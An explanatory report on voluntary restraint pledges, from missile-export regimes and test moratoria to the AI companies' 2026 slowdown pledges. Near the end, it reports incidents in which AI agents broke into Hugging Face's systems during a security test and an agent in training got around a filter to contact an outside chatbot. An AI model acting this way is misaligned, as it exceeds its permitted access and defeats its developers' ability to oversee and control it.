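China planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 nuclear power reactors over ten years, and American companies hoped to supply some of them. Zaborsky reports that State Department officials tied nuclear cooperation to China's export record and its membership of the group. China therefore had a large purchase at stake and less to lose than in the missile trade, where it had spent years building a network of customers. Three weeks before joining, it announced plans to supply Pakistan with nuclear technology that the group's rules would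 have forbidden. China argued that the deal predated its membership and went ahead, which angered many members.

Satellite launches, the reward the United States could offer China for not spreading missile technology, were also more dangerous to give, because they could spread that technology to China itself. After three Chinese rockets failed in the 1990s and destroyed American-built satellites, the manufacturers Hughes and Loral gave China rocket design information without the required licences. A congressional report in 1999 concluded that this had improved Chinese ballistic missiles.

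### India's route

India was another of the MTCR's targets, and it had long objected to export controls that held back its space programme. In July 2005 it promised the United States that it would follow the guidelines of both the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In return, the George W. Bush administration agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. This required the suppliers to change their own rules. In September 2008 they exempted India from the requirement that buyers put all their nuclear activities under inspection, so India could import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

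India joined the MTCR in June 2016. Italy had held up India's application during an unrelated dispute over two Italian marines whom India had charged with killing fishermen. Within months of joining, India agreed with Russia to extend the range of their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile, whose range they had kept just under 300 kilometres. China, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has blocked India's entry to that group, insisting that members belong to the Nonproliferation Treaty.

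India exported few missiles before 2005, so following the guidelines meant giving up possible future sales more than existing ones. The American offer explains India's change of policy much better than the members' example does, because India had seen that example for eighteen years without following it.

Some states follow the MTCR's guidelines without joining. NTI lists four that the members formally recognise (Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia) and four that have adhered less formally (Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia). All eight accept the rules but have no vote on them. Of these states, only Israel has its own long-range ballistic missiles. It made its pledge to the United States, and the pledge exempts it from possible American sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

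### Stopping after the last test

When India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, the Soviet Union and then Russia had not tested for more than seven years, and the United States had not tested for more than five. China had announced its own moratorium in July 1996. This restraint did not prevent the Indian tests or the Pakistani tests that followed on 28 May. Both countries then declared moratoria, which they have kept since.

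By then India and Pakistan had each shown that their weapons worked, and both faced American sanctions. Another test would have brought them less military benefit and more punishment than the first ones. The threat of a matching response was also unusually clear, since Pakistan had taken only seventeen days to answer India's tests. In the repeated game described earlier, this corresponds to almost no detection lag and a very fast reply.

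India later gained another reason not to test. It restated its moratorium in 2008 to win an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules, and a new test would put the resulting trade at risk. Pakistan has also kept its moratorium, without receiving an exemption, so trade cannot be the whole explanation. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar argues that such steps have bought time and created "pockets of predictability" but have not led to negotiated limits. Both countries have continued to modernise their nuclear and conventional forces rapidly.

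France and China also joined the Nonproliferation Treaty on easy terms. The treaty recognises states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Both had, so they could join without giving up any warheads. They mainly promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

France and China still took more than twenty years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had said since 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member. It announced in June 1991 that it would join, and China made the same announcement in August. China joined in March 1992 and France that August. China may not have wanted to be the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. It was also under American pressure over its exports, and Congressional Research Service (2002) lists its accession among several steps meant to ease foreign concern about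 them. The French example may therefore have helped, but by then joining required little and staying out was becoming awkward.

### The pledge not to destroy satellites

A more recent pledge comes closer to testing whether example alone can bring in other countries, because the United States offered little else when it began the pledge. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of such missiles and invited other countries to do the same. These tests leave debris that can hit other spacecraft. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) cites a count of 16 tests since 1968, which produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. Many countries can detect the debris, so the promise is easy to check.

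Canada followed in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) reports that 37 countries had made the pledge by October 2023: the 27 members of the European Union, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Costa Rica, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. Most are American allies, and none is in Africa. The total then barely grew. In August 2026, the European Union's *Conference on Disarmament* (2026) gave it as 38.

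Far more countries were willing to vote for such pledges than to make them. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution encouraging them. A South African representative told Sooi that voting for a short resolution was easy, but a national pledge required technical and legal advice that many developing countries lacked. Brazil urged others to make the pledge but had not made it itself. The Philippines, which has no such missile, thought the countries that have them should pledge first.

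Only four countries have destroyed satellites in this way. The United States made the pledge, China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

#### Why the others refused

China and Russia objected that the pledge was too narrow. It forbids one kind of test but lets a country develop, build and deploy the same missile, or attack satellites by other means. They wanted a binding treaty on weapons in space and had already drafted one. The United States and its allies oppose that draft, partly because it has no effective means of verification and leaves out missiles fired from the ground.

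Russia, China and Iran also accused the United States of trying to keep its own weapons while denying others a means of defence. The United States had already tested its anti-satellite missile, so it would lose less by giving up testing than a country that had not. The complaint makes sense coming from Iran but hardly from China or Russia, which have also destroyed satellites. Sooi adds that the pledge permits tests that deliberately miss, and that China has used such tests since destroying a satellite in 2007. These tests may deter an enemy as well as destructive ones do.

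A Chinese expert gave Sooi a reason that fits China better. In a grave crisis, China might want to destroy a satellite as a warning, and the pledge would take away that option. The expert insisted that refusing the pledge did not mean China was planning a test. The expert also recalled that in 2008 the United States shot down one of its own satellites and called it a measure to protect people on the ground. A country could do the same while keeping its pledge in name.

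American sponsorship made agreement harder too. A Russian expert told Sooi that Russia had voted no partly because its adversaries were promoting the resolution, and the Chinese expert said much the same of China. In the UNIDIR annex, Tong Zhao suggests that countries outside the two camps should propose such measures instead. Sooi interviewed fewer than a dozen governments and experts, all in one summer, and none of the countries that abstained took part. The interviews show how some officials explain the votes, but governments may have other reasons they do not share.

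In 2004 Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in outer space, and it has campaigned for other countries to do the same. By September 2023, 31 countries had made the pledge, according to Walton (2023). The pledge binds them only until another country places weapons there, which may already have happened. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had weapons in orbit, according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*. Russia and Belarus nevertheless endorsed the pledge again the following month.

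India has not moved towards accepting either camp's preferred pledge in place of a treaty. On 20 October 2026 its delegate told the UN that voluntary measures "can complement, but not substitute a legally binding instrument" (News India Times, *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty*, 2026).

### Who joined, and what it cost them

The 37 countries that followed the United States on satellite tests include none that had ever carried one out. Their pledges are not worthless, since France and Japan, for example, launch their own satellites and could probably build such a missile. But the pledge has not yet stopped any country that was already testing, apart from the one that started it. The other cases look different:

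| Joiner and commitment | Could it already do what it renounced? | What else it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| China, missile exports, from 1991 | Yes | American sanctions and satellite launches |
| China, Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Yes, though it kept its deal with Pakistan | Nuclear trade with the United States |
| India, missile export rules, 2005 | Yes, though it exported few missiles | Nuclear trade and missile technology |
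| Israel, missile export rules | Yes | Exemption from American sanctions |
| India and Pakistan, nuclear tests, 1998 | Yes, both had just tested | Sanctions and the other's response |
| France and China, Nonproliferation Treaty, 1992 | They kept their weapons | Recognised status and less isolation |
| 37 countries, satellite tests, 2022–26 | None had done it | Little beyond goodwill and less debris |

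Every capable state in the table had some reason to join besides the example of others. The cases are too few and too well known to prove that example never recruits such a state, but none clearly shows it doing so alone. This is easy to miss in membership figures. The MTCR at first admitted only exporters of missile technology, but Zaborsky notes that it later relaxed its standards and admitted countries such as Iceland that exported none. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code under which countries announce missile launches in advance, has about 140 participants. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan stay out, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026).

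Sanctions, one of the other reasons for restraint, were effective at getting promises from China but much less so at changing what its companies did. Access to technology and trade has a better record. It explains why India changed its policy and why China accepted the nuclear group's rules, but it works only if the members have something the outsider wants and can withhold it again later. Status is harder to separate from the other reasons. Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004) described China's bid as an attempt to look like a responsible missile power, but China was also hoping for satellite launches. Security needs matter most in explaining the halts to nuclear testing, which India, Pakistan and China all began only after finishing a series of tests.

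The members' example made joining easier for countries that had another reason to join, in a way that inducements could not. It showed that a major exporter could tolerate the rules, and it gave other countries rules to copy. When China wanted to satisfy Washington in 2000, it could use the MTCR's threshold instead of negotiating a new one, and India could adopt two complete sets of guidelines.

### The charge that suppliers run a cartel

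Critics of supplier groups say their members keep advanced technology for themselves and prevent poorer countries from catching up. The South African representative made a similar complaint about the satellite pledge, saying that rich countries had reached a certain stage of development and were now telling others not to reach it.

The MTCR replies in its pamphlet that it does not aim to disrupt legitimate trade or restrict peaceful technology. Any country may adopt its published guidelines without joining. Unlike a profit-seeking cartel, the members do not fix prices, and they give up missile sales they would make if they only wanted money.

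The reply is weaker on access. A rocket that launches satellites uses much the same technology as a long-range missile, so members cannot block one without hindering the other. Members also keep their own missiles. Because they admit new members by consensus, they can demand concessions unrelated to missiles in return for entry. Zaborsky describes admission as a bargaining process with political and commercial side payments.

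Countries that accept the restrictions do not always get what they expected. Brazil joined the MTCR hoping for foreign help with its failing space rockets, but the United States pressed it to cut back the programme instead. In 1998 the State Department held up Sea Launch, a commercial venture to launch satellites from a floating platform, and fined Boeing $10 million over technology it had passed to its Russian and Ukrainian partners, although Russia and Ukraine were both MTCR members. Given Brazil's experience, a country outside the regime could reasonably ask for the technology before agreeing to give up its exports.

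## Audits of companies' voluntary pledges

No one checks whether governments in a supplier group follow its rules. Companies are sometimes easier to check, because a government can require them to report what they do. The American chemical industry made a voluntary pledge shortly after such a law took effect, so researchers could compare the companies that joined with those that stayed out.

### Responsible Care

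In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices.

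King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that the codes demanded little. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but each set its own target, and a company could comply by using less office paper. Every year companies graded their own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

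Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They compared the members with the rest of the industry.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far above or below that estimate each factory was. They counted a company as improving if its factories became cleaner relative to similar ones.

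Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. In that test, the difference was not statistically significant, but the result relied only on the companies that changed their membership. The safest conclusion is that joining did not speed up a company's improvement, and it is uncertain whether joining slowed it.

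Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, companies outside the programme began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies that had not joined, in which case the pledge restrained those companies more than it restrained its members.

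Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were. The study measures only releases of toxic chemicals, although the codes also covered workers' safety and transport. Its models account for little of the variation in how fast companies improved.

King and Lenox's own explanation is that Responsible Care attracted companies with poor records, which gained most from looking like the rest of the industry and faced less pressure to improve once they had joined. In signalling terms, an insincere company gave up almost nothing by joining, so outsiders could not tell from membership which companies were sincere.

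By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped bring about improvements. He argues that effective programmes usually rely on outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks.

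### Nuclear operators that could punish each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Like Responsible Care, it was a voluntary body that an industry set up to rescue its reputation. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged it a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any one plant would threaten them all.

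INPO sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. The industry helps to write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe what happens to a plant that does badly:

1. INPO follows up its findings and, if the plant doesn't improve, takes the matter to the company's board.
2. The pressure can lead the company to replace senior managers or shut the plant down.
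3. The plant's rating affects what the company pays for insurance.

Peer pressure adds to this. At an annual conference, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see all the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO otherwise keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes operators more willing to admit problems. It also means the public has to trust INPO's judgement.

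Some operators challenged INPO during its first five years. After a review by senior executives, the industry gave it more authority.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government body that licenses reactors, backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its main source of income. When a chemical company ignored Responsible Care, the association would at most offer to help it.

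INPO's members also had less to gain from cheating. King and Lenox point out that there were few of them and that government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one. Safety also saved operators money. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that 1998 modelling by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The article puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million.

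The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care in that researchers have no non-members to compare, since every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. Some of the improvement may be due to the regulator, or to lessons operators would have learned from Three Mile Island anyway. Safer plants also earned more, so INPO's record does not show that peers can make a company give up profit. An AI developer that delays a model loses sales and may fall behind, which makes its pledge harder to enforce than a nuclear operator's.

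### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and publicly report what the models could do. None of the commitments required a company to hold back a model.

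Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only if these showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

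| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was about 53 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. These companies also had the most advanced models and the most reason to work on safety, so their scores do not show that the forum improved their conduct.

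The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was about 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the commitment's three parts, and nobody met all three. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, scoring 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

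Every company published what its models could do, which also helps sell them. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half the companies didn't make such models and got the points automatically.

A company that scored zero in this audit published no adequate evidence, but it may still have acted on its pledge. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company that explains its security in detail may help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

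King and Lenox could measure what factories released because the law made every factory report it, whether or not its owner had made a pledge. Wang and colleagues had only what the companies chose to publish. They also had no comparison group and no scores from before 2023, so they could not tell whether a company had changed anything because of its promise. They recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they have done about each part of it.

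### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies from several countries went further. Their main promises, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), were to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is a real promise of restraint, although each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

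The companies also promised to publish these rules as a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so. Those eight were all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) and five of the other seventeen companies. Publishing a framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check. It does not guarantee that a company will follow its framework, but outsiders need the document to check whether it does.

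*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outside reviewers examine whether companies follow their own frameworks. Two companies, Anthropic and G42, had promised such reviews by then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, provides for a review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a risk report on time without judging whether the model was safe. The Responsible Care codes had the same weakness, since they prescribed what managers should do but not how much pollution should fall.

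Anthropic also has outside experts review the reasoning in its risk reports, and the experts may publish their disagreements. This goes further than anything in Responsible Care's early years. But the reviewers can't raise Anthropic's insurance premiums or order it to stop training models, so they depend on public criticism to change what it does.

### Escape clauses

Several developers' frameworks also take account of what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it said, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to do the following:

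- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Critics objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is mainly about containing and monitoring the company's own models.

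Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause if it could not train or deploy models with adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. But the company turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

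The new policy still promises to delay a model, if necessary, in two cases. Both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that had helped to double the pace of AI progress. In the first case, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe. In that second case, Anthropic would match or exceed those competitors' protections, even if it had to delay its model to do so.

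| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Keeps its own requirements | No promise to delay |
| What changes this | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Evidence that Anthropic is well ahead, or that all close rivals are careful |
| Result | It may relax its requirements | It must delay if its own safeguards fall short |
| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | The requirements stay | There is still no promise to delay |
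| Who judges the evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The fourth row matters most because evidence about rivals is usually unclear. In that case, OpenAI's wording still holds the company to its requirements, while Anthropic's leaves it free to go ahead. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. In autumn 2026, several developers nevertheless made new pledges to slow down.

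#### Protection for a sincere company

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a company that holds back while its rival races gets 0, but it gets 1 if it starts racing too. An escape clause lets it start racing without breaking its pledge.

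A company may also be more willing to make a promise that it can withdraw. If its directors would abandon an unconditional pledge as soon as a rival pulled ahead, a conditional one describes their intentions more accurately. Rivals also learn from it how the company will respond, which could discourage them from racing. Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric nuclear tests had such a condition, and a treaty replaced it within two months.

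Anthropic gave up its pledge because it expected rivals to exploit it, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added a clause releasing it if a rival pulled ahead without adequate safeguards. An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a reason to include a release clause, but it doesn't explain why the policy should start with no promise to delay.

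#### One exit releases the rest

The main objection is that a single careless company can release everyone else from their pledges. Suppose a developer has five close competitors, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of taking adequate precautions. The chance that all five do is only 59 per cent, and with ten competitors it falls to 35 per cent. A pledge that binds only when every rival is careful is therefore likely to lapse as more companies reach the frontier, even if most of them are careful.

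One company's exit can also trigger another's. If a company lowers its safeguards in response to a careless rival, a third company then faces two competitors with weak safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than such a rival would slow this decline, but only if other companies promised the same.

An escape clause also makes a pledge less informative. A leader who ties his hands gains credibility because he will suffer if he breaks his word, and a clause removes that penalty whenever its condition is met. A company that always meant to race can therefore sign a pledge if it expects a rival to trigger the clause. After Anthropic's change, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments. He asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" His question assumes that other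 developers were relying on Anthropic's example, but they may have been watching its products more closely than its policies.

An escape clause does less damage when companies can tell whether its condition has been met. Any country with the right instruments could detect a Soviet nuclear test in the atmosphere. But to decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", a developer needs to know, among other things, how well the rival protects its model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues examined had published nothing adequate on that. Without this information, a developer could easily believe a rival was more careless than it was, or falsely claim to believe it.

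A narrower clause would reduce these problems. An independent reviewer with access to both companies could decide whether the condition had been met. The clause could let a company relax only the safeguard that its rival lacked, and require the company to restore that safeguard once the rival had adopted it. INPO's inspectors already have access to every competing operator's plants, but AI developers would have to give a reviewer similar access before any of them wanted to use the clause.

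## The AI developers' slowdown pledges of 2026

In autumn 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside reviewers in. They promised this as part of wider pledges about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. Each company made its own pledges, and no text made one company's duty depend on the other's.

### From a letter to an accord

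In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI could do AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

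The letter committed no company to anything, but it could still affect what rivals expected of each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, learning that a rival's senior staff also want a way to slow down could matter. However, signing required little of the signatories, and most of them do not set company policy.

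OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra*.

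On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, test models better, and study how models work and how to make them follow human intentions.

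Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman answered in less than a day, while Gorbachev had taken eight days to answer Bush in 1991, but Altman was matching only a promise to admit evaluators,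 because Anthropic had not yet promised to slow anything.

Later that month OpenAI stopped training again. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

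On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Such checks could support a slowdown, but they don't by themselves limit how fast a company trains its next model.

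### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps Anthropic had taken on its own initiative. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But he wanted companies to slow down enough to develop it safely.

The main step was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

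WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. A week of delay also means more lost progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that holds for Anthropic's work as a whole, six weeks of work in late 2026 produce about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

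The real loss is smaller because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that this research would recover part of the delay, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same article reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving staff probably slows progress more reliably than changing a start date, because engineers fixing security flaws cannot use the extra weeks to prepare a better training run.

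Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that this pause will last until the company gets better at flagging misuse. The pause limits who can use new models, but Anthropic can still use them in its own research.

### The fourteen-day wait

The other new step was a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

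The rule targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei said AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might be able to soon. Waiting gives researchers time to study a model before it helps design the next one.

How much this slows progress depends on the time between models. The table shows the share of that time in which a new model could help build its successor:

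| Time between new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| 60 days | 77% | None | None |
| 30 days | 53% | None | None |

With 180 days between models, Anthropic's wait sets it back little, especially since the previous model can keep working. The wait matters more if AI begins to produce new models every few weeks. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to 26 a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

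The rule depends on a clear line between capability research and safety research, and no such line exists. An engineer who uses a new model to make training more stable may be doing both. For now, Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and which models "advance the frontier".

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement called "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability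 threshold.

Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even an AI with exactly the right values if they could not understand it. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that they did not think AI companies alone should decide how far machines may surpass people. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

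They suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives the right word a probability of one in twenty each time has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives it one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI will publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

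Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out several gaps in OpenAI's proposal. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable in other ways. Because OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, outsiders cannot verify them.

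Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The two companies mainly disagree about who should set the limits. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among developers, and Amodei's on legislation.

Altman and Brockman announced no delay or waiting period to match Anthropic's. They pointed to OpenAI's September pause, which they said had come at a "real competitive cost", and complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The same uncertainty makes rivals race in an assurance game. Publishing perplexity figures reduces it slightly, and letting evaluators in could reduce it much more.

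### Embedded evaluators

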